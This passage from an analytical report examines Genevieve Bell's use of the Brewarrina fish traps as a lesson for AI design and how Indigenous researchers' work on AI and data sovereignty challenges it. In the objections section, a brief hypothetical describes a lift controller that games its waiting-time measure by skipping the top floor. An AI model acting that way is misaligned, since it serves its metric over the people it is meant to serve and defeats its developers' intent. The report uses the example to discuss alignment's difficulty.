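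Bell illustrates intentionality with an app that finds a sweater to match someone's trousers. In her interview with the Coller Venture Review, republished by the ANU School of Cybernetics, she says such an app depends on fast fashion, just-in-time supply, credit cards and trails of personal data. Its designers should ask what world the app will help create and whether that world is a good idea. The designers of a lift might ask whether tenants want their landlord to know when they go for coffee. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *About 3A Institute* likewise presents the six themes as a way of looking beyond the laboratory to what happens once many organisations adopt a technology.

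In the TED talk, Bell presents the traps before the questions, as an example of a long-lived system to build on. The six questions would still make sense without them. The question about indicators is most closely linked to Brewarrina, since Bell wants designers to measure sustainability, safety and responsibility as well as productivity. None of the six questions is directly about who will maintain the system or for how long, although that is the main lesson of her essay. Maintenance could perhaps go under assurance, but a designer might answer all six without considering what the system will need in its twentieth year.

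That would be a serious omission for the lift, because office towers stand for decades and a supplier may stop supporting the lift's software long before the building comes down. The lift's predictions also become outdated. Data, as Bell told the Coller Venture Review, is "always retrospective", and a lift trained on an office's habits in 2019 would have sent cars to empty floors in 2020. Somebody has to notice and correct such errors. At Brewarrina each family had its own pens, so people presumably knew who should repair a broken wall. In an office tower, the owner, the managing agent and the supplier may each think that correcting the lift's predictions is somebody else's job.

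The builders of the traps had to leave a waterway open for families upstream, so the people at one pen had to think about people who weren't there. The night cleaner in the tower is in a similar position to those families. If the software puts idle elevator cars where most people will want them, the cleaner has to wait for whatever is left, and the designers would have to account for that wait deliberately.

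### Objections to the analogy

The six objections below are original to this report rather than taken from published criticism of Bell. Some of the replies come from her statements, and the rest are the best available on her behalf.

Lasting systems get noticed because they lasted. People may have looked after other fish traps just as carefully and lost them when a river changed course. Brewarrina also has a rare bar of bedrock, which may explain as much of its survival as anything people did. To show that care made the difference, one would want to compare traps that had it with traps that didn't. The best reply is that Brewarrina itself provides a rough comparison, since its walls deteriorated once regular repairs stopped, on the same rock and in the same river. Settlers were also removing stone, so the comparison isn't clean, but it does suggest that upkeep was necessary. The argument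 in *Touching the future* needs only that. The comparison doesn't support the 2020 inference from long survival to safety and responsibility.

A second difficulty is that companies replace AI models within months, so an engineer's feel for one model may be of little use with the next, whereas a young Ngemba fisher could use most of what a grandparent knew about the river. Bell has a partial answer. She told the Coller Venture Review that the ideas that endure are stable enough to guide people but loose enough for others to reinterpret, and her account of the traps includes upgrades as well as repairs. On this view, a model can be replaced like a stone in the wall, but the arrangement around it should last, including the records of past failures and the people with authority to intervene. This works well for the lift, where the shaft, the building and the tenants all change slowly, but less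 well when a new model behaves in ways that no earlier record would have led anyone to expect.

Endurance can also be the wrong goal, because people should stop a harmful system instead of looking after it. Bell agrees, and told Seriously Social that designing and regulating a system also means "decommissioning it at the end because these things are not built forever". In the Garran Oration she lists stopping systems among the things that people need to learn, and describes her work as training people who can resist AI systems "where necessary". This is hard to reconcile with her essay's admiration for systems "built explicitly to endure". The history of the traps doesn't resolve the tension, since they declined through dispossession and damage and not because their custodians decided to close them. Custodianship offers a better reply. If the duty is to the river and the people who live from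 it, a custodian would have good reason to pull down a wall that harmed them. Bell doesn't make that argument, but it would suit her purposes better than praise of endurance.

Rules that work in one place may not work everywhere. The rules at Brewarrina applied to one stretch of river, among people who knew whose pens were whose and feared the spirits that punished interference. A company that offers one chatbot in a hundred countries can't rely on such shared knowledge and beliefs. Bell would probably reply that it shouldn't be one chatbot. In the TED talk, she allows for many AIs, and in 2023 she said that people should want multiple futures because not everyone wants the same one. The traps also served several nations, so their rules did reach beyond a single group. A hospital or a mine could set local rules for its own systems. But if one company runs a model from a few data centres,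 local rules would require it to give other people some control over the model. That is a political demand, which the company could refuse even if it admired the traps.

Bell accepts that her argument yields questions and no specifications, which an engineer might object to, but she considers this a strength. She writes that history may not provide answers but should allow people to ask better questions, and she suggests that cybernetics lasted because it was "a framework not a prescription". Still, a question changes a design only if somebody has to answer it and a bad answer has consequences. Asking "Who will maintain this in 20 years?" in a workshop has little effect, but a buyer of lifts could turn the question into a contract term requiring the supplier to hand over the code and train a successor before withdrawing support. Bell's framework doesn't cover who should have the power to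 insist on this.

The last objection concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goal its developers intended. The traps at Brewarrina offer almost no help here, because stone walls do not learn and so cannot find unexpected ways to score well on a measure. Suppose that engineers train a lift to cut the average waiting time of the passengers it carries, and it learns to skip the top floor, whose occupants give up and take the stairs. Asking about intentionality would make the engineers say what they wanted, and asking about indicators might help them see that their measure was bad, but neither would tell them how to train a system that reliably did what they meant. Bell's best reply is that she is working on a different problem, that of who chooses the goal and who has to live with the result, and that a lift that did exactly what its engineers meant could still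 serve the wrong people. That is fair, but an engineer who took all of her advice would still need to find a method for alignment elsewhere.

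## Indigenous authority and the responses to Bell's case

Nobody appears to have published a sustained criticism of Bell's use of the fish traps. That is weak evidence that her argument is sound, because those known to have taken up her ideas are mostly colleagues, students or an organisation that had hosted her. Work by Indigenous researchers who were not writing about Bell is a harder test. They have been building and criticising AI from their own traditions, and much of what they want resembles what she wants. But some of them argue that knowledge held under obligations to a community stops working, or stops being legitimate, when someone separates it from those obligations and presents it as a general lesson.

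### Direct responses to Bell

The Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes long-term thinking, recommended *Touching the future* to its readers in a notice made up of one introductory sentence and a quotation from the essay. The notice is more publicity than assessment, because it doesn't evaluate Bell's argument and she had already given a talk for the foundation.

According to ANU's catalogue entry for Bell's *Decolonising Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Rachel Adams, a researcher in South Africa, recorded the lecture as one of the earliest academic uses of the term "decolonising AI". The entry dates Adams's article, *Can artificial intelligence be decolonized?*, to 2020, but it came out in April 2021. Using a term early is a modest kind of influence, and Adams (2021) develops the idea differently from Bell. She writes from South African debates about race and colonialism,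 and doesn't cover the AI that Indigenous communities are building.

The most practical use of Bell's ideas is software for controlling weeds. In *Culturally responsible AI to care for biodiversity and values on Country*, Ocampo describes joining Healthy Country AI for his final master's project at the 3A Institute in 2020. CSIRO developed the system with Bininj Traditional Owners and Indigenous rangers in Kakadu, where invasive weeds were damaging native species and cultural practices. A machine-learning model classified drone photographs of the land, and the rangers saw the results as maps of the infestation. The developers sorted the footage by the six seasons of the Bininj calendar, which follow changes in the sky, rain, plants and animals. They also wrote privacy rules that matched how the community manages access to knowledge.

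The maps showed rangers where the weeds were, but not what would happen if they treated one patch and left another. Ocampo wrote an algorithm that simulated the treatment and the weeds' later spread, and built a dashboard, Strategy Planner, where rangers could compare the likely results of different plans before choosing one themselves.

He drew three lessons. The first was that designers should ask whose categories a system uses. He took this idea from a 2017 talk in which Bell suggested putting a label in front of "AI", which shows that what people think of as plain AI is Silicon Valley AI. A self-driving car that runs on it may have no category for a kangaroo. The second lesson, which he traced to Wiener, was that software should support people's judgement instead of replacing it. The third was that local communities should take part in the design.

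Ocampo says the maps eventually led to a recovery in biodiversity, but he gives no figures and reports no results from rangers using Strategy Planner. The six-season calendar is a good example of his point about categories, though his account does not mention the fish traps or suggest that Bell's question prompted anyone to adopt the calendar.

Daniell and Moggridge discuss the traps, cite Bell's essay, and add a rule about who decides, which her argument lacks. They say traditional custodians should either lead any proposal concerning Brewarrina or give it their free, prior and informed consent, and that the process of asking should benefit rather than burden them. They have heritage and water policy in mind, but the same rule could apply to anyone who wants to use the traps as a model for AI.

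### Indigenous-led work on AI

Angie Abdilla's method, Country Centred Design, is older than Bell's interest in the traps. Her company, Old Ways, New, published it in 2016, a year before Bell moved back to Australia. Any influence may well have run from Abdilla to Bell, who has since credited her.

The method has four cycles: culture, research, strategy and technology. A team first consults the custodians of the place where it will work and puts itself under their authority. It then asks how Country and its custodians have dealt with similar problems, and uses the answers to plan. The team writes technical requirements only after successful tests with the community. Bell's six questions, by contrast, mostly assume that somebody has already decided to build a smart lift.

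In *Out of the Black Box*, Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) tried the method on AI. Their group of Aboriginal researchers and practitioners began work under an Elder, Aunty Bronwyn Penrith. In one thought experiment, an Aboriginal man comes to treat his smart fridge as a brother, and the group asks whether his niece would have to call it Uncle. In many Aboriginal kinship systems, a man must avoid exchanging goods with his mother-in-law, so they also ask whether the community would punish the man or the fridge if the fridge gave her his yoghurt.

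The joke led the group to see that a programmer could restrict automated decisions the way an avoidance rule restricts certain dealings. The software would stop at decisions of a certain kind and wait for a suitably qualified person to approve them. To build this, the group proposed that a team turn a cultural ethic into a standard, the standard into a protocol and the protocol into code. This is more specific than anything in Bell's work, and it came from people who live under avoidance rules.

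*Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) has a closer link with Bell, though a small one. Lewis and colleagues quote her 2017 question, "if AI has a country, then where is that country?", and answer that AI's present country shuts out most of the world's ways of knowing. The rest of their essay responds to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, whom they criticise for keeping human flourishing at the centre. Drawing on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, they ask whether people should bring AI into their circle of relations, and what they would then owe it. Bell, by contrast, is mostly concerned with what machines do to people and places.

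"Making Kin with the Machines" states that none of its authors speaks for a community, and it reports disagreement about treating AI as kin. Archer Pechawis, a Plains Cree artist, raised the idea at a dinner with mostly Native friends, and most of them opposed it, some fiercely. Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, said he would accept an AI as kin "but with a proviso", pointing out that people treat a baby giraffe and a grandchild differently. Suzanne Kite, who writes from Lakota thought, argues that a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines that supply its materials.

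Abdilla and colleagues reject the central idea. "Algorithms are not our kin", they write, and an automated system has no more agency than a toaster. Abdilla had worked with Lewis and Noelani Arista on a position paper the year before, so the two sides know each other's work well. Because Indigenous scholars disagree about AI, anyone who cites "the Indigenous view of AI" has to specify whose view they mean.

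Jessica Russ-Smith, a Wiradyuri woman at the Australian Catholic University, and Michelle Lazarus of Monash University use the same example as Bell without mentioning her. Their Monash Lens article, *AI for life*, presents Aboriginal fish traps as technology that cares for Country and illustrates them with a photograph of Brewarrina. It says the traps let fish populations thrive, a stronger claim than the evidence from Brewarrina supports. Its theory comes from *wayanha*, a Wiradyuri concept of transformation in which nothing simply begins or ends. On this view, today's AI carries on the culture of earlier technologies, including those that settlers used against Indigenous people. Russ-Smith and Lazarus want AI that is local, built for a purpose and led by First Nations.

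Their book, *The AI (R)evolution* (2025), calls for AI grounded in justice, community values and First Nations knowledge. ACU's *Rethinking AI through First Nations Knowledge* reports on a public discussion of the book, where Russ-Smith said that AI had put many white people in the uncomfortable position of having their knowledge taken without permission. This raised the question of "who owns knowledge, who has the right to that?"

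These projects share Bell's interest in relationships and responsibility, but they mostly give custodians or communities a stronger role.

| Source | Who holds the knowledge | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bell | Generations of people at Brewarrina, from whom others can learn | Mostly designers, as they answer her questions |
| Ocampo | Bininj people, rangers and scientists | Rangers choose the plan, and community rules shape access to data |
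| Abdilla and colleagues | Particular people, according to Country, gender and standing | Custodians and Elders, before anyone chooses a technology |
| Lewis and colleagues | Elders and knowledge-keepers of particular peoples | Members of each community, who may disagree |
| Monash Lens | Sovereign First Nations | First Nations, as leaders of local projects |

### The challenge from authority

Bell calls Brewarrina a knowledge base on which people could build contemporary systems. That assumes the knowledge will still be useful and proper to use once it is separated from the people responsible for it.

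Abdilla and colleagues tested the practical half of this assumption with a genetic algorithm, which "breeds" a population of candidate solutions by combining parts of them over many generations. The candidates often become too alike, and the search gets stuck. Aboriginal marriage rules had kept small human populations from inbreeding, so the team thought the same rules might keep the candidates varied. They used the marriage system of a woman on the team. Members of each of its four groups may pair only with members of one other group, and the pairing determines which groups the offspring belong to.

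The group normally insisted on having the right Aboriginal person involved at every stage. This time they broke that rule to see what would happen, and gave the tests to non-Indigenous programmers after explaining the system to them. The programmers left out death. Their algorithms did well for a few generations and then became too numerous, so the programmers culled them, keeping the "fittest", and limited how many females could mate. Several clans died out, and the programmers refilled them with random newcomers. The system ended up performing exactly like random selection.

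In its second attempt, the group gave each clan its own territory on a graph and had the algorithms expire after three generations. The group still needed a birth rate that would keep the population stable. Knowledge of that rate is women's business in the marriage system, but only a man was briefing the programmers. The experiment failed again, and the authors concluded that Indigenous knowledge has very little use outside its context.

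That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because the programmers changed several things at once and the paper doesn't show which of them caused the problem. A computer scientist could reasonably say that half of a method failed and that the whole method might work. But the authors have a good answer, which is that part of the method is knowledge only certain women may hold. If they are right, nobody can write out a complete specification for outsiders without breaking the law it is meant to express.

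The challenge is also moral. Kathryn Gledhill-Tucker attended a 2024 workshop that Abdilla designed with two members of the ANU School of Cybernetics, and describes eel traps as ancient automated systems, much as Bell might. But Gledhill-Tucker adds in *Reflection* that knowledge is a privilege and a responsibility, and writes, "We do not assume access to a story just because we want it." This conflicts with the practice of companies that train large language models, which more or less assume that access.

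In *Agentic Entanglements*, Hélène Frichot (2025), a non-Indigenous scholar of architecture, describes how university students may see a slide or two about eel traps and fish fences in their first weeks and then move on. She cites the Trawlwulwy scholar Lauren Tynan's warning that researchers, including Indigenous ones, can approach Country with an "extractive mentality". Frichot doesn't mention Bell, and Bell's essay is better than a slide because it dwells on the river and its people. But a talk on AI that shows the traps for a minute before moving on to design questions runs the same risk.

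*Relational Futures*, Carlson and Worrell's study of how Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are responding to AI, bears on whether anyone could separate this kind of authority from a person. The study combined an online survey of 36 people with yarning circles, in which 22 people discussed their experiences as a group. The findings are preliminary and come from small samples, so they show a range of views but not how common each view is.

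In *No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility*, Carlson and Worrell (2026) describe showing participants a picture of an "AI Elder", an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear, and asking whether one could be useful, for example in reconnecting people with their culture. Participants bluntly asked whom the Elder would speak for, whom it would answer to and how it could have a real relationship with a community. The researchers conclude that people trust Elders for their relationships and their accountability over many years as well as for their knowledge. By the same reasoning, a database could contain every recorded fact about the Brewarrina traps without having any of a custodian's authority.

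Bledsoe (2026) reports in *Been briefed* that the participants used AI a great deal, though with mixed confidence in it, and saw possible benefits for language revival and access to services. One feared that Indigenous people would be left behind. Matt Heffernan, a Luritja technologist who was studying applied cybernetics at ANU when he wrote *We know 'the system' has long failed Aboriginal people*, is more optimistic. He admits to a perhaps naive hope that Indigenous people can "hack these systems" and use them for self-determination.

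### Consent, benefit and control

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge. "Data" here includes stories, recordings and information about rivers and animals. Two sets of principles describe what the right involves: CARE (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) and OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession).

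Suppose a company wants to train a model on recordings about the Brewarrina traps and sell the model's advice to water managers. Consent means telling the custodians what the recordings are for before collecting them, and accepting a refusal. Benefit means the community gains something it values, such as paid work on the river. Control lasts longer than either, because the custodians could decide who hears a recording, correct mistakes and withdraw material later. Withdrawal would be hard with today's AI, because deleting a file from a training set doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The company and the custodians should therefore settle these questions before training starts.

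*AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that have worked badly for Indigenous people. An eye-screening tool in Australia produced many false positives among Aboriginal patients. Its developers had trained it only on data from Chinese clinics, and it probably failed to allow for differences in retinal pigment. In New Zealand, a child-protection algorithm referred Māori children to the authorities far more often than actual cases justified. The University of Melbourne team also found useful projects, including an app that identifies wildflowers and plays their names in the Noongar language.

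These examples come from the team's review, which the University of Waikato's *Indigenous AI* lists as a 2025 journal article. The review covers 53 studies published between 2012 and 2023, so it includes little about the models people use now, although unrepresentative training data is still a problem. The team wants governments to turn CARE and OCAP into binding law, and developers to design systems with communities before deploying them. The Macquarie University report on *Relational Futures* similarly recommends giving Indigenous people formal decision-making roles in AI governance.

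*Indigenous Data Sovereignty and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Prehn, Carlson and colleagues, explains why advice alone may not be enough. Governments in Australia and similar countries have long used data for colonial control, deciding how to categorise people and whose knowledge counts. A company that trains AI on those records may automate those decisions, however good its intentions. Bell's questions might lead a designer to notice this, but data sovereignty would give the people in the records the power to act on it.

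### What Bell can say in reply

Bell has a good reply to much of this. Learning from a public example is different from extracting restricted knowledge, and her lesson about upkeep depends only on the public fact that people at Brewarrina kept putting the stones back. The traps are on state and national heritage lists, and Aboriginal guides explain them to visitors at the museum beside the river. Bell also names the Ngemba. Her own schooling left out the traps, and a rule against outsiders discussing them would help keep them out of schools.

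She could add that Abdilla and colleagues published an outline of a marriage system and drew general advice from it for people who build AI. They evidently think some lessons can be used outside their original setting, provided the right people decide which ones.

Bell doesn't say in her reply who those people are in her case. Someone who can see the traps from the riverbank doesn't necessarily have permission to say what they mean, and crediting the custodians by name doesn't give them a say in what lesson is drawn. Bell puts upkeep first, but a Ngemba custodian might have started with Baiame's instruction to share the traps, a rather different lesson for a technology company.

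It also does not give them a share of the benefit. The traps have helped Bell explain her approach to AI in talks and essays. Someone who uses the traps as a model of maintenance could help pay for the work that Bradley Hardy and his colleagues were doing in their spare time. They could also ask the custodians what the lesson is, and accept correction. Bell could do all of this and still use the example.

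A harder problem is that her reply works best for the most general lesson, that people should keep repairing what they depend on. The more distinctive rules, such as the one about the open waterway, belonged to a body of law that people on the river could enforce. A family at Brewarrina that blocked the channel would have had to answer to its neighbours upstream, whereas a software company that borrows the idea can drop it when it becomes expensive.
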